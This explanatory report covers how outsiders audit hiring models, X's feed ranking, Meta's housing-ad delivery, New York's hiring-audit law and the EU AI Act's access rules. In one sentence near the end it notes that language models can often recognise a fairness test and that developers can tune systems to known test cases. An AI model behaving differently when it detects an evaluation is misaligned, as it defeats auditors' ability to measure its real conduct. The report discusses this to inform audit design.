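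To get a clearer idea of an applicant's chances, the researchers asked pymetrics to run its models on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants as if each had applied everywhere, and obtained results for 939 people on 495 models. Each person got at least 52 recommendations. The researchers then limited each person to models that shared applicants with the jobs that person had actually applied for. Under this limit, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. In the real data, 84% of people submitted only one application.

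This experiment would be almost impossible with human recruiters, who cannot assess the same person for 495 jobs without getting tired or remembering their earlier assessments. It required only a vendor willing to run the models, not access to the weights.

### Limits of the outcome study

About 62% of the applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study, although pymetrics had told the 2020 auditors that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey. Employers could stop pymetrics from asking, which may explain the difference. The researchers left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had stated their race. They expect their totals to understate the problem, since they missed both people and positions. That is likely for the number of people affected, but the impact ratio at a given position could be too high or too low if the people who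 answered differed from those who did not.

The study applied a US standard to hiring around the world. London was the most common city in the data, so US law may not cover every affected position. Where it does, adverse impact is a reason to investigate an employer, not proof that it broke the law. An employer may be able to defend a test that predicts job performance, but Bommasani and colleagues had no performance data. They also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with a smaller gap. The legal position is unsettled because a 2025 executive order called into question the US government's use of disparate impact, the doctrine behind the four-fifths rule.

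The study does not explain what caused the gaps. Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game uses balloons to measure attitude to risk, and a friend of Bana's pointed out that risk looks different to someone living in poverty. The models also learned from each employer's existing staff, who may not have been very diverse. The code audit offers some support for the proxy explanation. Wilson and colleagues compared traits between pairs of racial groups in their dataset and found significant differences in 18% to 33% of the comparisons, depending on the statistical test. As with the X-ray networks, this does not show that the models used the differences.

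A technical audit could test the guess by retraining the model for one of the 82 positions without the balloon traits and checking whether the gap shrank. With 64 traits, the test would be quick to repeat for each game. The 2020 auditors had the tools for this test but did not know which positions were affected. The second team had that information but had to ask pymetrics to run the models.

Both teams depended on the company's cooperation, and the outcome study may make other vendors less willing to cooperate. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union does for large online platforms. Their access ended on December 31, 2025, and the agreement required them to delete the data within 24 hours. Anyone who wants to check their results now needs permission from Harver, which owns pymetrics. Harver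 did not respond to a request for comment on the study (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*).

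## Ranking networks at X and Meta: published code and measured delivery

Pymetrics could decide who audited its models and what they saw. X and Meta, both larger companies, have opened themselves to other kinds of scrutiny. X, formerly called Twitter, has published much of the code that ranks posts, so anyone can see how it calculates a score without asking for access, although the code doesn't show which posts will do well. Meta, which owns Facebook, has kept its ranking networks private. In a settlement with the US Justice Department, it accepted limits on how unevenly it may deliver housing ads. Its figures show who saw an ad, but not why those people were shown it.

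### What X has published

In March 2023, Twitter first released code for its For You feed, which mixes posts from accounts a person follows with posts from accounts they don't follow. A neural network predicted how likely the viewer was to take various actions on a post. The software multiplied each probability by a fixed coefficient and added up the results. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, by New York University's research centre CSMaP, cites a reading of the documentation in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a like counted half as much as a retweet. The company later set the reply coefficient at 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The original release left out key settings, some of the inputs, the trained weights and the data.

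In January 2026 X replaced this code with a new version. xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* describes a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, adapted from the Grok-1 language model. It predicts a viewer's actions from their past likes, replies and shares. According to the documentation, quoted in PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

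That may make for a better feed, but it leaves less for an auditor to read. An auditor can find a programmer's rule favouring some accounts in the code, but if a network learns the same preference, it is in the weights. Wiedemann makes a similar point in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, saying that earlier versions had revealed preferences for Elon Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. Measuring how each party's posts perform does not promote either party, so an auditor would still have to check whether the ranking used the measurements. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the 2023 and January 2026 releases "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

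The documentation for a later release, xAI's *x-algorithm* (May 2026), lists information that the software collects about each viewer, including followed topics, IP address, mutual follows and posts already served. The code also estimates the viewer's gender and attaches a confidence score, according to the blog post *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*. This matters to an auditor because gender is a protected attribute. How much the estimate changes anyone's feed depends on the trained weights. The May release included only a small two-layer demonstration network, not the weights that X uses in production, according to the AI-assisted analysis *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026).

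*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported that on 13 August X published the working coefficients and the code that filters posts. X also began testing a tool that shows people any labels that might limit the visibility of their account or posts. According to *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026), X said it wanted people to be able to judge "whether the system is fair". The tool can help someone whose posts X has restricted, but an auditor would have to collect labels from many people in each group to find out whether X restricts one group more than another.

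### One post's score

The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces the August code, with help from AI. For each request, the software gathers a few thousand posts, and the network makes about sixty predictions for each one. The basic score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

where p is the prediction for one action, usually a probability, and w is its coefficient. These coefficients are settings that people at X choose, and are separate from the weights that training sets inside the network. The table uses X's coefficients with made-up predictions for one viewer and one post, and leaves out the other actions.

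| Action | Prediction | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10% | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Reply | 2% | 5 | 0.100 |
| Copy the link | 0.5% | 20 | 0.100 |
| Time spent on the post | 10 seconds | 0.004 per second | 0.040 |
| Report | 0.01% | −234 | −0.023 |
| Total | | | 0.267 |

If the viewer does not follow the author, the software then multiplies the score by 0.75, which lowers it to 0.20. If this is also the author's second post in the batch, the software multiplies the score by a further 0.625, which lowers it to 0.125. But if the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is not a reply or repost, the reply coefficient rises from 5 to 20 and the 0.75 multiplier does not apply. The score is then 0.57, nearly three times the 0.20 that the same predictions produce when the viewer does not follow the author.

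The formula multiplies each coefficient by a prediction of what the viewer will do, and does not count what other people have done. After the August release, many people divided the report coefficient, 234, by the like coefficient, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report coefficient has to be large to matter when the predicted probability of a report is one in 10,000.

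The reliance on predictions also limits what a reader can conclude from the code. The formula raises a post's score when a reply is likely, whether that reply would be friendly or hostile. Suppose a differently trained network put this viewer's chance of replying at 6%, because the post is insulting and the viewer tends to argue. The reply term would then contribute 0.30, and the total would rise from 0.267 to 0.467, with no change to the code or its coefficients.

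Comparing coefficients between releases can mislead for the same reason. The reply coefficient was 27 times the like coefficient in the revised 2023 version and ten times in August 2026. The lower ratio does not establish that X now values replies less, because the new network may predict replies more often than the old one did.

Some rules in the code could affect groups differently even though they don't mention any group. When a viewer does not follow a post's author, the visibility filter applies 26 more checks to the post, and the software gives it less weight. If members of a minority have fewer followers outside their own group, these rules may keep their posts from spreading as widely. An auditor who reads the code has reason to test this, but would need data on who follows whom.

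### Experiments with the feed

Researchers can run experiments on X without the weights because users can choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023, before the first code release. They collected the posts the algorithm ranked highest for each user and the most recent posts from accounts the user followed, then asked the user to rate them.

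Of the political posts the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. Participants said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those posts to the chronological ones. Because each person rated both feeds, differences between users can't explain the gap. But the study measured reactions to single posts and did not test whether months of such posts change anyone's opinions.

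*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the feed changes users' opinions. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions in a conservative direction. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching had no significant effect on which party they identified with or on hostility between the parties.

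Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers found that the ranked feed promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after returning to the chronological feed. This plausibly explains the asymmetry, and it means that an experiment that only turns an algorithm off can miss an effect the algorithm has already had.

A careful reader of the 2023 code could have predicted part of what Milli and colleagues found, because the large reply coefficient suggested that posts that start arguments would do well. The reader could not have predicted the ten-point difference in anger, or that users would not prefer the selected posts. The conservative tilt was even harder to foresee. It could have come from the network's predictions, the choice of candidate posts or which users were most active at the time, and the experiment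 does not separate these causes. The change in opinions depends on the people reading, so even the full weights would not have revealed it.

The experiments, in turn, could not have revealed that X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by 0.75, which is easy to find in the code. Both also tested the algorithm as it was in 2023. X has since replaced the network, and nobody can tell from the 2026 code whether either result still holds.

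### How an ad for everyone reaches some people more than others

Advertising raises the same problem, with the difference that US law restricts discrimination in housing ads. Suppose that a landlord advertises a flat on Facebook and asks Meta to show the ad to every adult in a city. The ad can still go mostly to one group. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe the auction that decides which ad a person sees. Each competing ad gets a score:

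$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}$$

The estimated action rate is a network's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Suppose a landlord bids 1 to advertise a flat, and the ad's quality score is 0.01. The network predicts a 3% chance of a click from Anna and a 2% chance from Beth, so the ad scores 0.04 for Anna (1 × 0.03 + 0.01) and 0.03 for Beth. If the best competing ad scores 0.035 for both of them, only Anna sees the landlord's ad.

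If the network's predictions for white users more often resemble its prediction for Anna, the ad's audience will be whiter than the city, even though the landlord excluded nobody. Other advertisers can cause a similar skew by bidding more for one group. Researchers have measured such skews by running pairs of ads with identical targeting and comparing who saw them.

In June 2022 the Justice Department simultaneously filed and settled a lawsuit alleging that Meta's housing ad system broke the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay the maximum civil penalty of $115,054, as Reuters (2022) reported. Meta also agreed to stop using a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's chosen audience, and to build a new system to reduce differences in ad delivery by sex and estimated race.

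### What the settlement measured

The result was the Variance Reduction System. It compares two sets of people. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the part of it that saw this ad. The system then counts impressions, meaning single showings of an ad, and calculates

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

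For each group g, e is its share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received over the 30 days, and d is its share of the impressions of this ad. The result is the smallest share of the ad's impressions that would have to go to different groups for the two sets of figures to match. (Statisticians use "variance" for something else.)

| Estimated race | Eligible share | Share of this ad | Difference |
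|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 9% | 6 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 17% | 3 points |
| White | 55% | 64% | 9 points |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

In this made-up example the differences add up to 18 points, so the variance is 9% and the ad passes the settlement's looser limit of 10%. Yet Black users received only 60% of the impressions that would match their eligible share, while white users received 116%. The ratio of these figures is 0.52, far below four-fifths. A limit in percentage points is lenient towards small groups because even a large relative shortfall for them is only a few points.

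The settlement also did not require every ad to pass. It set the share of housing ads that had to stay within each limit over a four-month reporting period. Imana and colleagues list the targets:

| Variance limit | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
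| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Some allowance is reasonable, especially for ads with few impressions. If an ad gets 300 impressions and each is equally likely to go to a man or a woman, the variance will exceed 5% about 8% of the time by chance alone. With 1,000 impressions, this will happen less than 1% of the time.

But the targets are set as a share of ads, regardless of how many people see each one. Because housing data was not available, Imana and colleagues examined 32,867 political ads on Meta and found that a few large campaigns accounted for most impressions. If Meta left out the largest 19% of such ads, as the 81% target allows, the limit would not apply to 79% of impressions. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but the reported figures would not rule it out.

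Another weakness is that the measure counts impressions rather than people. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero.

### Estimating race

Meta uses the sex that users state on their profiles and omits impressions where it is unknown. It does not ask users their race, so it estimates race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. This method starts from the racial mix of people with the user's surname and adjusts it for where the user lives.

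Suppose there are only two groups, and 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. One user with this surname lives in a postcode that is home to three in every 10,000 Black Americans and one in every 10,000 white Americans. The method multiplies the two figures for each group, which gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The estimated chance that this user is Black is therefore 1.2/1.8, or 67%. For someone with the same surname in a postcode where the two rates are reversed, the estimate is 0.4/2.2, or 18%.

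Meta assigns each person to the group with the highest probability, using a threshold of 50%, so it would count the first user as Black and the second as white. It would put about 33 of every 100 people like the first user in the wrong group, and about 18 of every 100 like the second.

Such errors tend to hide disparities. Suppose that an ad reaches 10% of Black users and 20% of white users, and that the errors are unrelated to who sees it. The ad then reaches 13.3% of the first set, which Meta counts as Black, and 18.2% of the second, which it counts as white. Meta would measure a gap of about five points instead of the true ten. Imana and colleagues cite evidence that ignoring errors in the estimates can lead auditors to understate disparities, and they suggest using algorithms that account for the uncertainty.

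### Adjusting the bids

The system measures variance repeatedly while an ad runs. If one group is receiving too few impressions, the system changes the bids to make the ad more or less likely to win auctions for particular people. In the earlier example, multiplying the landlord's bid for Beth by 1.3 would raise the ad's score to 1.3 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.036. This would just beat the competing ad, so Beth would see the landlord's ad.

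The component that chooses the adjustment receives the latest variance measurement and a list of numbers summarising Beth as a viewer, but not her race or sex. It has learned from past data whether raising or lowering a bid for such a person is likely to reduce the variance. The list may well contain information about race, as the activations of the X-ray networks did. Here that would help the system, since it could hardly correct a racial skew without such information.

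Continuous monitoring has an advantage over a one-off audit such as Gender Shades. Meta's system can detect a skew within hours of an ad's launch, including one caused by recent retraining of the company's networks.

### The outside reviewer

Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse the eligible and actual impressions by group for each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, along with its own calculation of the variance. Guidehouse recalculated the variance, worked out how many ads were within the limits and compared the result with the targets.

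The review could catch an arithmetic mistake or a missed target, but not false or incomplete input data. The reviewer ran no ads and received no information about costs. Meta added random noise to the impression counts to protect users' privacy, and did not disclose how much. Guidehouse noted in a verification report that disaggregated data was not available, so it created a synthetic dataset to supplement its analysis. It concluded that the 50% threshold for estimating race might affect the results but was reasonable because it was considered best practice.

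The arrangement's written terms were stronger. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, Meta had to provide any information necessary to verify compliance, and a court would settle disputes over what that included. But the targets concerned only variance, so verifying them arguably did not require examining the networks or the cost to advertisers.

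### Testing the system with paired ads

Imana and colleagues tested the system using only an ordinary advertiser's account. They ran each ad twice, once with a label declaring it a housing ad, which should switch the system on, and once without. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because Meta bans unlabelled housing ads but does not seem to reject other ads that carry the label. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

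Meta tells advertisers the region of the people who see an ad, but not their race. The researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to build lists of 30,000 people with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. They took the Black voters from one set of regions and the white voters from another, so they could tell a viewer's race from the region Meta reported, without guessing from surnames.

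There were 18 pairs of ads for race and 18 for sex. Without the housing label, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With the label, it was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15, which is good evidence that the system reduced racial skew in these ads. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the label.

The exact percentages are less certain because the researchers could not see the eligible shares. They estimated those shares from the average delivery of the ads with the label, which assumes that the system works. Shares calculated from the sizes of the audiences that Meta matched to real accounts were almost the same, so the assumption seems safe enough.

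Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where no legal targets applied. With no label, the hair product ad went to Black users 60–65% of the time. A housing label reduced this to 43–44%, close to the estimated eligible share of 42%, but a job or credit label reduced it only to 55–60%. The variance for those labels stayed above 10%. The test used only one ad, repeated on three audiences, but the contrast suggests that the legal targets mattered.

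Reducing the variance also reduced the ads' reach and raised their cost. Across all 36 pairs, the ads with the housing label reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of the six tests of the hair product ad, fewer people in both of the groups compared saw the ad when it had the label. The system made delivery more equal in those tests by showing the ad less to both groups, an effect that philosophers and lawyers call levelling down.

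The researchers showed that this was avoidable by also splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of tests, each group saw more of the ad than under Meta's system, at a lower cost per person. Landlords could not easily split their campaigns this way, because the settlement bars Meta from offering them targeting options based on protected traits. Meta could do it for them, using the same estimates of race. The results would still need monitoring, because equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions.

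### The cause of the skew and the end of the settlement

Meta's system changes the bid but not the predicted action rate. In the landlord's auction, the network still predicts 3% for Anna and 2% for Beth, and nobody outside the company knows why. Years after the settlement, all of the unlabelled ads still had more than 10% variance by race, which confirms that the underlying skew remained. An auditor who could see the total value Meta calculated for each person, and its parts, could work out how much of the skew came from predicted clicks and how much from competing bids. Imana and colleagues suggest giving auditors this access in a form that protects users' privacy.

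This kind of correction lasts only as long as the company runs it. The U.S. Department of Justice's public summary of the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists five reports by Guidehouse up to the end of 2024. The department last updated the page in January 2025. Court oversight was due to run through 27 June 2026. The agreement did not provide for reviews after that date, and the department has not announced on that page what would replace the oversight.

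Part of the arrangement continued after the term ended. On 9 July 2026 Meta's policies still required US advertisers to declare housing, employment and financial ads and to use restricted targeting for them, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms. That rule limits what advertisers may request, but it does not commit Meta to adjusting bids or to any limit on how unevenly the ads reach people. An outsider could check whether Meta still adjusts bids by repeating the paired ads, which would cost at most $1,440 for all 36 pairs.

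## New York City and the European Union: what the law lets auditors see

Pymetrics, X and Meta each chose or negotiated what outsiders could examine, but legislators can take away some of that choice. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish an outcome audit of certain hiring software. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to document how their systems work, and lets public authorities examine the training data and, as a last resort, the source code. Most of the EU requirements that matter for bias will not apply until December 2027.

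### What New York requires

Under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen applicants or staff seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer is responsible even if a vendor built the tool, although the vendor may arrange the audit. The auditor can't have helped to develop or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. Auditors don't need the city's approval. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly audits of large online platforms, is stricter about independence. According to Cen and Alur, the act bars firms from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row and from selling it other services in the year before or after an audit.

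The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out the calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined, so the audit covers groups such as Black women, which the pymetrics code audit left out. These rows come from the rule's example of a tool that screens résumés.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
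|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Only the last row of the full example has a ratio below 0.8, and selecting one more woman would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group, like this one, that makes up less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

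Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 50 from each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them come from the first group, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

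The audit normally uses records of real decisions, which may come from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the employers need not have been hiring for similar jobs. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains hardly any of its own decisions. A pooled ratio can also pass while the ratios for many individual jobs fail, as happened at pymetrics. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, for which the department has set no standards.

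The employer must post a summary on the employment section of its website and keep it there for at least six months after it last uses the tool. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. But the law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied and may keep using the tool unless another discrimination law forbids it.

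### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Among the 267 employers with openings in the city, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and an outsider cannot see how much weight either gives the output. Wright and colleagues call this situation null compliance, meaning that a missing audit is not evidence of a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not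 apply to them. Another employer had posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, because a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue them. Auditors interviewed for a companion study reported that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. Published audits therefore probably show better results than the average audit, though nobody can tell by how much.

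Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the 116 audits they had located by November 2024. The samples differ, but much of the gap comes from counting ratios in one study and audits in the other. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 9 in 386 chance of being below 0.8, 42% of full audits would contain at least one.

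Missing data is a bigger problem. The city does not let auditors guess applicants' race or sex, as Meta does with surnames and postcodes, so people who decline to answer drop out of the calculation. This happened in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the missing people could change each result. If a tool selected s of the n applicants known to belong to a group, and x applicants did not state their group, then

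$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{true selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The city's résumé example leaves out 250 people. In the very unlikely case that all of them were Black and the tool had rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170/640, or 27%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the missing people instead had the same racial mix as the rest, about 38 would be Black, and rejecting all 38 would still lower the ratio to 0.77. Across the published audits, 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 on the first assumption and 28% on the second.

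About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results had nothing to do with the hiring tool. Gerchick and colleagues also found apparently identical results in reports posted by different employers. Pooled data could explain this, but the reports did not make clear whether the employers' data had been pooled.

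### Enforcement in the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaints hotline never reached the agency that enforces the law. That agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

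Even the second review could not show how many employers had ignored the law. All 32 companies were on the list because researchers had found their published audits, so a company that used a covered tool and published nothing would have been missing.

The agency accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt on the blog of a consultancy that sells these audits. The agency promised to handle complaints better, consult the city's technology office and ask companies to demonstrate their tools, but it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Applicants seldom know how an employer weighs their scores, so waiting for complaints is a poor way to enforce this law.

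The city's approach became more aggressive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Samuel Levine. In October The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has also gained money, staff and a research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More inspections could lead to more published audits with fewer mistakes, but would not change what the audits measure.

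### Why the required figures do not show a cause

A New York auditor needs only the number of applicants in each group, the number in each group who were selected or scored above the median, and the number of people whose group is unknown. Quite different tools can produce the same figures.

Suppose one tool rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than six months, and another rejects anyone without a professional licence. Each rule excludes 40 of 100 applicants from group A and 58 of 100 from group B, so both tools have selection rates of 60% and 42% and an impact ratio of 0.70. The licence may be essential to the job, while the employment gap may have little bearing on it. An auditor would have to see the rules, or test the tools with made-up applications, to tell them apart.

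The figures don't show error rates either, because nobody records whether the rejected applicants could have done the job. The law allows an auditor to examine more than the minimum. But Wright and colleagues point out that employers and their auditors usually lack access to the vendor's software and training data, and the law doesn't require the vendor to provide it.

### What developers must document under the EU's AI Act

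The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and reserves the heaviest for "high-risk" uses. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and identifying faces at a distance. The list also covers targeted job advertisements but not housing advertisements. Many medical devices that contain AI count as high-risk under a separate provision.

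Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider to write a technical file describing the system's architecture, what the system optimises for, and the main design choices and assumptions, including assumptions about the people it will be used on. The file must also explain where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. It must include signed test reports, the system's accuracy for specific groups and the metrics used to check for discriminatory effects. The provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market.

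For the toy lending network, such a file should include the developers' reasons for using years at address and the network's accuracy for different groups, both of which a New York summary lacks. But the public cannot read the file, and the provider writes it. If the provider never tested for a particular bias, an authority could read the file without learning of that bias.

### When authorities can see data, code and weights

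Article 74 lets market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products on sale, demand the documentation and the full training, validation and test data where these are relevant and necessary for their work. They do not have to try other methods first. The provider can give access remotely, for example through a programming interface.

The conditions for access to source code are stricter. The authority must make a reasoned request, and it must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and checks it could do with the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

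Article 74 does not mention weights. As X's releases showed, a neural network's code can be public without revealing the behaviour that matters, which depends on its weights. Annex VII does allow access to the trained model and its parameters, but for a notified body, an organisation that checks certain products before they go on sale. The notified body must first exhaust all other reasonable means and make a reasoned request, and trade secret law still applies.

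Providers of hiring and credit software assess their own systems, without a notified body. Notified bodies' power to examine a trained model will therefore matter mainly for some face recognition systems and for medical devices that need outside approval, such as many programs that read X-rays. National authorities also have general powers under EU product law to inspect embedded software and reverse-engineer samples. It is less clear whether those powers would cover the weights of a hiring model that runs on a vendor's own servers.

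Large language models come under separate rules. If a developer's written answers are not enough, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this. These powers could in principle allow tests on the internals of commercial models such as GPT and Claude, which Karvonen and Marks could examine only from outside.

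Others have less access. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain the documentation and, if it is insufficient, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. A rejected job applicant can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision, but cannot inspect the system. The Act gives independent researchers no general right of access.

### Using sensitive data to detect bias

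An auditor can't measure a gap between racial groups without knowing people's race, yet EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process that information. Age and sex don't have this special protection. Article 10 of the AI Act creates an exception for finding and correcting bias in high-risk systems. It applies only if the processing is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would be inadequate. The provider must restrict access to the data, document why it is needed, and delete it after correcting the bias or when the retention period ends.

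The provider also must not pass these records to other parties. This protects the people in them, but it could make an outside auditor's job harder, since the auditor might have to work on the provider's premises or computers. The exception does not require anyone to state their race, so missing data could hamper European audits as it has New York's.

In 2026, the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on amendments that extend this exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, while keeping the test of strict necessity.

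### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Papers written before 2026 usually give 2 August 2026 as the date when the high-risk duties begin. The amendments postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and face recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

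Until then, the access powers in Article 74 have little practical use for high-risk systems, because the requirements they would be used to check do not yet apply. Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect will generally be exempt unless the provider significantly changes their design, although those used by public authorities must comply by a later deadline. Breaches can then bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Wright and colleagues estimate that New York can fine a tool's user at most about $547,500 for a full year of daily unlawful use.

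### The US federal position

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. An employer in New York that publishes a low impact ratio is therefore less likely to face federal enforcement than it was in 2023. But the order did not repeal the employment statute, so workers can still bring disparate impact claims in court.

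A second order, in July 2025, requires language models that the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Suppliers can show this with documents such as system prompts, specifications and test results. Where practicable, agencies are to avoid requiring suppliers to disclose model weights. A federal agency could still test a model's outputs for bias, but it usually could not run a white-box audit.

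### How much access an audit needs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits are not rigorous enough. Auditors have to guess which inputs to test, and they cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot gives the same answer to applicants of every race, the model may be treating them equally, or a filter may be hiding a difference. An auditor who sees only the final answer cannot tell which, and any hidden bias could return if a customer switched the filter off.

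Cen and Alur instead ask what minimum access would answer a given question. Companies want to protect trade secrets, and auditors have limited time and money and could not design a new procedure for every company's training process. Cen and Alur compare a black-box audit of software with the same audit of a human hiring department. Every recruiter would have to assess a stack of test applications and could behave better because someone was watching. Cen and Alur argue that software can process the same stack quickly and will behave as it does in practice.

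That last claim is too strong, because a developer can tune a system to known test cases and language models can often recognise a fairness test. An auditor can reduce these risks without access to the weights by keeping the test cases secret and comparing the results with records of real decisions.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that queries are useful but that auditors often need more access. Casper and colleagues want deeper access by default whenever the stakes are high enough to warrant more scrutiny, while Cen and Alur would have the auditor justify each extra level.

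The experiments in earlier sections give each side some support. Steering pointed to a gender gap in Llama, but a better choice of names then revealed the gap without access to the model's internals. The agents in AuditBench also did best with black-box tools. But no number of queries would reveal mislabelled X-rays if the test labels had the same errors.

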